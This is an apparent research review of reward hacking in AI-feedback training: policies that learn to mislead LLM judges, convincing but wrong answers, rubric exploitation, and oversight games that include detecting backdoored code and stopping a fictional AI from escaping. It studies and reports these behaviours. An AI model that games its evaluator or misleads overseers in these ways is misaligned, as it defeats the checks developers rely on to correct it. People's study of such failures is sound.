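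The best-of-100 example cannot produce such a decline because style there is independent of quality. The winner's expected quality is a fixed fraction of its score, here one fifth of 5.61, so selecting from more answers always raises expected quality a little. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to outputs unlike anything in the evaluator's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the evaluator may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers so long that they are worse.

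Larger evaluators did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every evaluator size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. In the formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79. The gain still peaks for any β above zero, so a better evaluator allows more optimisation before quality declines, but it doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe.

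The score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked after about the same amount of optimisation as that of one with 1.2 billion, though the larger policy gained less because it started out better. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes in any detail, and they warn that their laws may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate the evaluator deliberately.

Later work has extended the laws to other methods. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference pairs without a separate preference model, so the policy has no separate evaluator to exploit. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results well, with GPT-4 judging quality. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*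 (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for it, and develops a theory that treats the data and the policy's distance from its starting point as separate budgets.

### Reasoning judges that trained a policy to mislead

The preference models in Gao and colleagues' study gave scores without reasoning. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning judges would hold up better. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of its scores to train Qwen3 models as judges. The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning judges had up to 8 billion. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then improved through reinforcement learning.

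Each judge was then used to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge scored the policies on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

Most policies trained against judges that did not reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and let the gold-standard score peak higher, as Gao and colleagues' laws would suggest, but none prevented it.

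With 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs of the Llama policy and found that it had learned to mislead the judge, so the rising score did not show that reasoning had solved the problem. Throughout the sample, the outputs did not do what the user had asked and contained text that made this failure look like the right response.

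The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The benchmark's correction for style did not expose the problem, since it raised the policy's score from 85.6% to 89.6%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 86.2% on those prompts and 90.8% on creative writing.

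The Qwen policies did not do as well on this benchmark, so policies trained this way do not always succeed against an unfamiliar judge. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the starting models. Still, an 8-billion-parameter policy misled two much stronger judges. The gold-standard judge's prompt already told it to look for manipulative content, and rewriting the prompt several times to counter this particular strategy did not help.

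### Agreement before training and results after it

The judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge did not predict how they would perform in training. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance) multiplied by 100. The last column shows how the gold-standard judge scored the policies trained with each judge, late in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score |
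|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The gold-standard judge wrote the rubrics, which listed criteria for each prompt. They raised agreement with the gold-standard judge slightly, but the policies still exploited the judge that used them. For a judge without special training, they raised agreement much more, from 41.7 to 60.9. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning agreed with it less often than the judge with rubrics did, yet produced the opposite result.

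Judges that reasoned at greater length were harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 and 200 tokens (word fragments), compared with 982 for the standard version. The policies exploited the 43-token judge most severely. The 200-token judge did better, but not as well as the standard version.

"High" in the table means high according to a judge that the Llama policy had learned to mislead. A likely explanation is that judges trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b also acquire its weaknesses, so the same responses fool both. If so, the experiment gives little evidence that reasoning makes a judge harder to fool.

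*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking for creative writing. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold-standard judge more often than judges that answered immediately, as they usually do on static tests. But the gold-standard judge rated the policies trained with the immediate judges higher in seven of eight settings. The uncertainty intervals excluded zero in five of the eight.

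The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only by reinforcement learning, and the judges that Liu and colleagues trained this way also failed. The gold-standard judge answered immediately in Raychev and colleagues' study but reasoned in Liu and colleagues' study. In each study, the judges that worked most like the gold-standard judge seemed to train the best policies. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance could explain part of their result. When they had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the immediate judges' policies in 42 pairs, close to an even split.

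They also found that more training could make a judge agree better with the gold standard but train worse policies. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. A policy could also be rated highly despite writing repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

In mathematics, researchers can compare a policy's score with its accuracy, so they don't need a gold-standard model that might also misjudge the answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and learn from those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou had suppressed the model's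 reasoning when it wrote its answers. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and was usually right, the gap was much smaller, at about 9 percentage points.

After training, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly organised. A judge with no preference for length or formatting would have accepted them too. Models that had played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers afterwards. Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 77%, and the share accepted unanimously by a panel of three models from different families rose from 44% to 55%.

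Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern across 12 pairs of judges and small policies. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for one policy rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No policy's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained about 5 points, so the judge had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear gain either way. Larger judges from the same family were fooled less. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one wrong answer in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

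The same thing happened with a more capable policy in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), where the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The policy adopted an authoritative tone and added comments that seemed to come from the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

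Outside mathematics, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and three stronger models later checked the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typically, the judges gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited a claim that the response only implied. Both judges made almost the same mix of errors, but GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many.

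Training with a better judge was not enough to make the responses better overall. Even with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the strong models preferred the trained policy's responses when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's when they judged without them. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria rewarded the presence of particular information, so adding claims was a good way to raise the score. The policy therefore gained from length without any judge having to prefer length itself.

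### Retraining the evaluator

One reply is that developers can retrain the evaluator on whatever the policy has learned to exploit. Gao and colleagues' law gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If developers divide the same total amount of optimisation into k rounds and train a new evaluator for each, the final gold-standard score rises by

gain = β × d × log k

so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The gain also comes entirely from the β term, so retraining does not remove the part of the problem shown in the best-of-100 example, where selection is divided between quality and irrelevant variation.

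Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small models and a 7-billion-parameter preference model in place of people. Reward hacking decreased from round to round, and training each new evaluator on the data from all rounds so far gave the best results. For most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from bad behaviour learned early.

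Blocking a single weakness is less effective. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one type of empty answer, and the policy exploited another. Their exposure scores had correctly predicted the replacement in three of the four runs, so developers could at least use such scores to decide what to fix first. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty criteria before training starts, which would address some problems that a better judge cannot.

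All of this depends on labeling the new failures correctly. Wolf and colleagues' labels were correct by definition because they came from the gold-standard model. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold-standard judge gave the misleading outputs high scores, so retraining the judges on those scores would have taught them to reward such outputs even more.

### Limiting the optimisation

If quality rises before it falls, developers could stop training in time. They also commonly add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve quality for a given amount of change in the policy. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented reward hacking.

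Limiting optimization can also sacrifice real improvement. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the policy with the weakest constraint reached the highest gold-standard rating. In the best-of-100 example with σ = 10, choosing among only 10 responses would lower the expected quality of the chosen response from 1.12 to 0.69. Limiting how far style can vary would instead recover most of the lost quality.

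Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence for limiting style directly. They trained a critic alongside the policy to argue against each solution. Without a word limit, the critic's texts grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. But restricting one feature does not always work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length did not reduce reward hacking and might have made it worse.

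Knowing when to stop training is also hard. The training judge's score doesn't help because it keeps rising, and tasks without checkable answers may have no reliable measure of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. It compares the probability the policy assigns to a response when given the criteria with the probability it assigns to the same response without them. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the three strong models rated the policy highest. But the signal tracks how those models apply the criteria, so it would not reveal that the criteria were incomplete.

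*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the target harder to exploit by ignoring a random subset of the criteria at each training step. Dropping 30–50% of them worked best and improved scores from a stronger judge on other benchmarks. As with the first results for Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, this evidence is only as reliable as the stronger judge.

### Changing how the evaluator judges

Another option is to have the evaluator do more work before each verdict. Zhou asked the judge to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. Asking it to recompute the solution while checking had not helped, apparently because the answer it was shown influenced the calculation. When Zhou had the judge commit to its own answers during training, it accepted no wrong answers throughout training.

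This works only if the judge can solve the problem. A judge that solves 93% of the problems independently can accept at most 7% of wrong answers, but one that solves 30% can accept up to 70%. Essays and advice have no single answer for the judge to commit to.

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' study points out possible errors for the judge to check, so the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself. With the critic, peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy no longer fell after the peak. A policy trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. But the critic also learned to raise trivial objections, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations and errors.

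### Human audits

In Liu and colleagues' study, people reading the outputs found what the gold-standard judge had missed. An audit needs some outputs chosen at random or from among the highest-scoring ones, because reading only the cases where two AI judges disagree can miss the same problems. In this study, the training judge and the gold-standard judge both gave high scores, and GPT-4.1 was misled too.

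A small audit will find a strategy that the policy uses all the time but can easily miss a rare one. If a share p of outputs has a flaw, the chance that n random outputs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An audit of 100 outputs therefore has a 37% chance of missing a flaw that appears in 1% of outputs, and an audit of 300 has a 5% chance. Audits can also correct the researchers' measurements. Wang checked 300 answers that the judges had accepted but the marking program had counted as wrong, and found that the program had misread 17 of them.

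The reader must also be able to recognise the flaw. Anyone can see when a response has not done what the user asked, and a careful reader will notice that 5, 8 and 28 do not add up to 31. An invalid step in a long proof or a misleading summary of medical evidence is much harder to spot. Zhou cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who evaluated them. A policy could therefore learn to pass human audits too if developers used the results as a reward. Keeping some audits out of training avoids that direct pressure, but developers then cannot use the labels from those audits to correct the evaluator.

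## Would an evaluator stay ahead of an equally capable policy?

An evaluator can become more reliable and still leave the policy it judges with more weaknesses to exploit, because the policy improves too. Suppose an evaluator overlooks 1 in 100 kinds of bad response. If a policy tries 500 kinds during training, about 5 will earn a good score. If a later evaluator overlooks only 1 in 1,000 but a later policy tries 10,000 kinds, about 10 will.

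### What each side has in its favour

The evaluator starts only after the policy has finished its response. It can use more computing time to check the response than the policy used to write it, run code, look up sources, use a reference answer or combine the verdicts of several copies. But the policy has thousands of attempts, receives a score for each, and needs only one weakness that the evaluator keeps rewarding. Liu and colleagues' small policy misled much stronger judges in this way. Thorough evaluation also takes a lot of computing time, because any extra time per verdict is multiplied by the number of attempts.

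Some of the evaluator's advantages may shrink as policies improve. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined an experiment in which people who could question a language model answered exam questions better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Perhaps participants gave their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't, which works only while people know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions outside their expertise, which GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Showing them arguments for both answers first did not help overall, though it helped when GPT-4 was wrong. Reference answers have a similar limit, since somebody must already know the answer.

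### Oversight as a game between two players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H the opponent's, then

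P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

so a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time. They then related each rating to the model's general ability g, which they took from its rating on Chatbot Arena:

E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α × (g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

Below g₁, the model is too weak to play the game properly. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points to its rating in the game. Above g₂, more general ability doesn't raise its rating, just as it gives neither player an advantage when both have mastered tic-tac-toe.

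The table shows the projected success rates when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two models have argued | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly hostile | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
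| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge that guessed would succeed 50% of the time. The rates also allow for intermediate overseers, where a weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. The rates are extrapolated, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won at most about half their games against the weakest overseers.

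All four rates concern an overseer weaker than its opponent, and Engels and colleagues give none for equal strength. Their model does imply that equal general ability need not mean equal chances. If both sides gain Δ points of general ability, the overseer's lead in the game changes by

change in lead = (α_G − α_H) × Δ

Suppose the two start level, with α_G = 1 for the overseer and α_H = 0.5 for the opponent. After both gain 400 points in general capability, the overseer leads by 200 points in the game and wins 76% of the time. If the slopes are swapped, it wins 24%. By this reasoning, oversight between equals should become easier over time in three of the four games and harder in Backdoor Code. But once both players reach their upper plateau, the lead stops changing, so an overseer that wins 76% of games at that point will keep losing 24% however capable both become.

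The favourable slope in debate is weak evidence about a policy that faces no opponent. More skilful debaters did not defeat the judge more often, but one would expect that when any gain in skill also helps the debater on the true side. The unfavourable slope in Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic, because stronger models wrote more working flaws, but these were no harder to notice than those of weaker models. In every game, researchers told the opponent to win but didn't train it against the overseer, so it never had the many attempts that a policy gets. Chatbot Arena ratings, the measure of general ability, come from human votes and so may partly reflect style.

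### Judging the answers of newer models

An evaluator that stays the same while policies improve can lose accuracy even if no policy trains against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted nine models into a weaker, mostly older group that solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems at the first attempt, and a stronger group that solved 42–50%. They trained three LLM judges, each by three methods, to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same weaker model. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on pairs from the stronger models. The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, had the smallest loss under one training method and the largest under another.

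The study suggests that judges lose accuracy on stronger models' answers mainly because those answers are unfamiliar, rather than because better models make mistakes that are harder to detect. When Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from the newer, stronger models, eight of the nine were more accurate on those answers than on the weaker models' answers. They scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on the newer answers than judges trained on older ones, and did nearly as well on the older answers, sometimes better. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers also helped. With one method, the three judges' losses shrank from 5.5, 1.6 and 3.2 points to 2.9, 0.4 and 0.8.

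Regular retraining therefore seems able to keep up with ordinary progress, at least in mathematics, where the correct answers are known. But nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, in one case by 10.2 points, and the largest judge usually lost the most.

### When the evaluator and the policy share mistakes

If an evaluator has the same misconceptions as the policy, it will accept the wrong answers that the policy is most likely to give. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap with a similarity score. Like Cohen's κ, the score corrects for chance agreement, and it rises when two models favour the same wrong options. Nine LLM judges, which were not given the correct answers, then marked free-text answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them,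 even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

Greater capability had two opposing effects. Larger judges were less swayed by a model's similarity to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for the four smallest judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the three with at least 70 billion parameters. But among 130 models, the more accurate ones shared more mistakes with models of similar ability from other developers, and Goel and colleagues do not know why. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in far more capable models, and the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old.

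More effort may not remove the overlap in errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with typed decision models. Even at high effort, the LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and the errors remained correlated in the companies' more expensive models. Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters also disagreed.

Using several evaluators helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine LLM judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

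effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding similar judges without limit would raise it only to 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Many of these sentences are ambiguous, so some of the shared answers counted as errors may be a reasonable minority reading. However, a panel choosing between better and worse responses on RewardBench was also worth only 2.0 votes.

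Choosing evaluators from different companies is an obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. If two evaluators accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two evaluators each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of those claims. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.36, both would accept 4.2%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving each evaluator's error rate reduces it to 2.0%. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. The shared error they measured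 was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another kind of classifier it was slightly higher across families than within them. In this respect, the argument from discernment is right to stress accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the answers. If two evaluators both accept "61 is larger than 72" and both accept "61 is smaller than 72", they must share an error. The method misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Training an evaluator to be consistent makes these missed cases a larger fraction of all shared errors.

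Evaluation therefore still requires correct labels from outside. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is equally capable or less capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of its verdicts can more than halve the number of correct labels needed.

### Superhuman skill and robustness in Go

Weak opponents can exploit even programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponents won more than 97% of games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well themselves. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn to use it.

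In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether retraining would fix this weakness. KataGo's developer had added examples of the losing positions to its training, and the new version never lost to the original opponent. But after further training, which used 8% as much computing power as the defence, the opponent won 92% of games. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which the program and its opponent took turns to improve. The final program could defeat all the earlier opponents, but a new one trained with less than 5% as much computing power beat it in 81% of games. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't fix the weakness either.

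Searching further ahead made the program harder for that new opponent to beat, but the last opponent from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the program searched about a thousand times as much as it needs for superhuman play. Most of the successful strategies were variations on one theme that amateurs quickly learn to handle. The program had learned to defend against particular examples without learning what they had in common.

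An evaluator that stays fixed while a policy trains against it is in much the same position as KataGo. The comparison is imperfect, because the Go opponents could query KataGo's network about any position, whereas a policy usually receives only scores. KataGo had also learned mainly from games against itself, while language models learn from far more varied material. But Go should be the easier case, because it has few legal moves and no dispute about who has won. The results refute the general claim that superhuman average skill prevents easy exploitation, but they don't show how often a capable language model would have such a weakness.

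### Does robustness grow with size?

Evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, then used automated attacks that append text to change the verdict. Two of the tasks, judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness, came from human preference data and resemble an evaluator's work. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on harmlessness but not clearly so on helpfulness. Across all the tasks, size alone did not reliably make models more robust.

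Howe and colleagues also trained models on examples of the attacks and compared the computing power that each side needed. The relation was roughly

attack computing needed = c × (defence computing)^s

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, a defender that quadrupled its computing would force the attacker only to double its own. The attacker had this advantage at every size tested. Larger models started from a better position, though, and if that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually cost more than defending it. They also cite earlier work in which more reasoning time made language models reliably more robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that larger models cost more to attack, without an equal gain in robustness. The attacks in these studies are not style cues, and an evaluator's reaction to a confident tone could follow a different trend.

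### Using the policy's ability to help the evaluator

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger systems. Two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides between them. If pointing out a falsehood is easier than defending it, the judge gains from the debaters' ability without having to match it. An evaluator could then keep pace with the policy because the debaters improve along with it.

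Debate succeeded in some early experiments by supplying missing evidence, because the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues summarise that study's results as showing that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator as capable as the policy might therefore gain little from a critic of the same ability, unless the critic had more time or better tools.

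In the most recent experiment, debate had a clear benefit for human judges but not for AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, which is still not far above chance. Among AI judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that decline may be noise. Three other leading models changed little. The AI judges had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers, but a method meant for supervision should at least not make a judge worse.

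Discussion among several judges did not reliably help either. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. A mix of models may therefore matter more when evaluators exchange arguments than when they only vote.

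Training the debaters makes some difference, as Kenton and colleagues' critic kept a weaker judge accurate for longer. They also weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited the judge faster, but letting the policy reply to the critic restored accuracy to almost the level reached with the normal judge. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic made slow progress, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when they trained it directly for that, so convincing a fixed judge took a different skill from recognising the right answer.

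Competition between models may not be the best arrangement. In the 2026 paper *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two stronger models worked through their disagreement together before a weaker judge decided. This beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

### Persuasive machines and AI evaluators

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a serious concern for any plan in which people make the final judgment on a policy's outputs. But donating to charity is not a mistake, so success at raising donations doesn't show that AI can make people accept false answers more easily than true ones.

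The result also doesn't show that AI evaluators would be as easy to persuade as people are. LLM judges in 2026 mark down emotional answers, so an appeal that persuades a donor might lower a response's score. But an evaluator that had learned human reactions more accurately could be easier to persuade with such appeals.

Carro and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In one condition, a single Claude Opus 4.5 argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, right or wrong, and the judge could question it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as judge fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. People's accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but they started near chance, so they had fewer correct answers to be talked out of.

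## What does this imply for alignment by AI feedback?

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values its developers intend. Developers now use AI feedback for this, so the model being trained can learn whatever the evaluator rewards, including a style rewarded by mistake.

### From written principles to trained behaviour

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI feedback to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. In place of those labels they wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution. The training has four steps:

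1. A model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests, criticises each answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app and then revised its answer to warn that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
2. The researchers fine-tune a model on the revised answers.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model chooses the better one according to a principle.
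4. The researchers train a preference model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Some later methods leave out the preference model and use an LLM judge's scores directly, as Liu and colleagues did.

The method corrected a preference that an earlier assistant had learned from people. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so that assistant had become evasive. The new assistant explained its objections instead, and crowdworkers rated it less harmful at the same level of helpfulness. But these crowdworkers had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. People told the same thing might have provided better training labels too.

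Bai and colleagues also tested whether language models could recognise the better response, using 438 comparisons, about half of them new and mostly about subtle harms. Larger models did better, reasoning helped, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human labels. The researchers set two conditions for AI supervision of very powerful systems. The supervisor's capability must keep pace with the system's, and the supervisor must stay aligned with the intended goals. An evaluator that still gives some weight to style could be capable enough without being fully aligned with those goals.

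### What laboratories disclose about current practice

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Claude models use this constitution to write training conversations and responses and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can train future Claude models on this data, so one generation of Claude can help grade the next.

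Anthropic keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous behaviours, such as helping with a biological attack. For most other cases it prefers explanations, because rigid rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. Explanations also leave more to the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator can fairly easily check whether a response broke a specific rule, but it is much harder to check whether the response was wise or honest in spirit, and the evaluator could more easily mistake a conscientious tone for those qualities.

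Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in full and acknowledges that its models may not live up to it. The announcement does not identify the models that rank responses, describe their instructions or report how often their rankings change when only the wording changes. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it, and the announcement does not specify whether these include any evaluators. Bai and colleagues disclosed more about their evaluator in a 2022 research paper, including its accuracy and many of its prompts.

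OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of checks: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to bring out bad behaviour. These checks can reveal the effects of a biased evaluator. But they examine the trained policy, so they may not show which of the evaluator's verdicts caused a problem.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he argued that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results it can verify. For AI evaluators, this could mean that developers publish perturbation tests others can repeat.

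### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. A plain answer says no, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative. Another answer sounds more conscientious but is much less useful, because it stresses how much the patient's safety matters and recommends professional advice without ever mentioning bleeding.

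An evaluator that only slightly prefers a conscientious tone would still choose the plain answer here. The preference matters more when the answers are otherwise equal. If the evaluator chooses the more conscientious-sounding of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a preference model that fits these choices perfectly scores that answer 0.2 higher.

Now suppose the policy writes four answers that all contain the warning about bleeding, and two of them open with an expression of concern. The scores are 5.2, 5.2, 5.0 and 5.0, with an average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The training method that Liu and colleagues used adjusts these scores to +1, +1, −1 and −1. The adjusted scores would be the same if the answers that open with concern had scored 2 points higher instead of 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the preference, so the policy may soon open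 nearly every answer with concern.

That would matter little if the answers still included the warnings. But on harder questions, the policy may be unable to identify which drugs interact. All four answers then lack the warning, and the one that sounds most concerned scores highest. Training would therefore push the policy hardest to sound conscientious on the questions it is least able to answer correctly.

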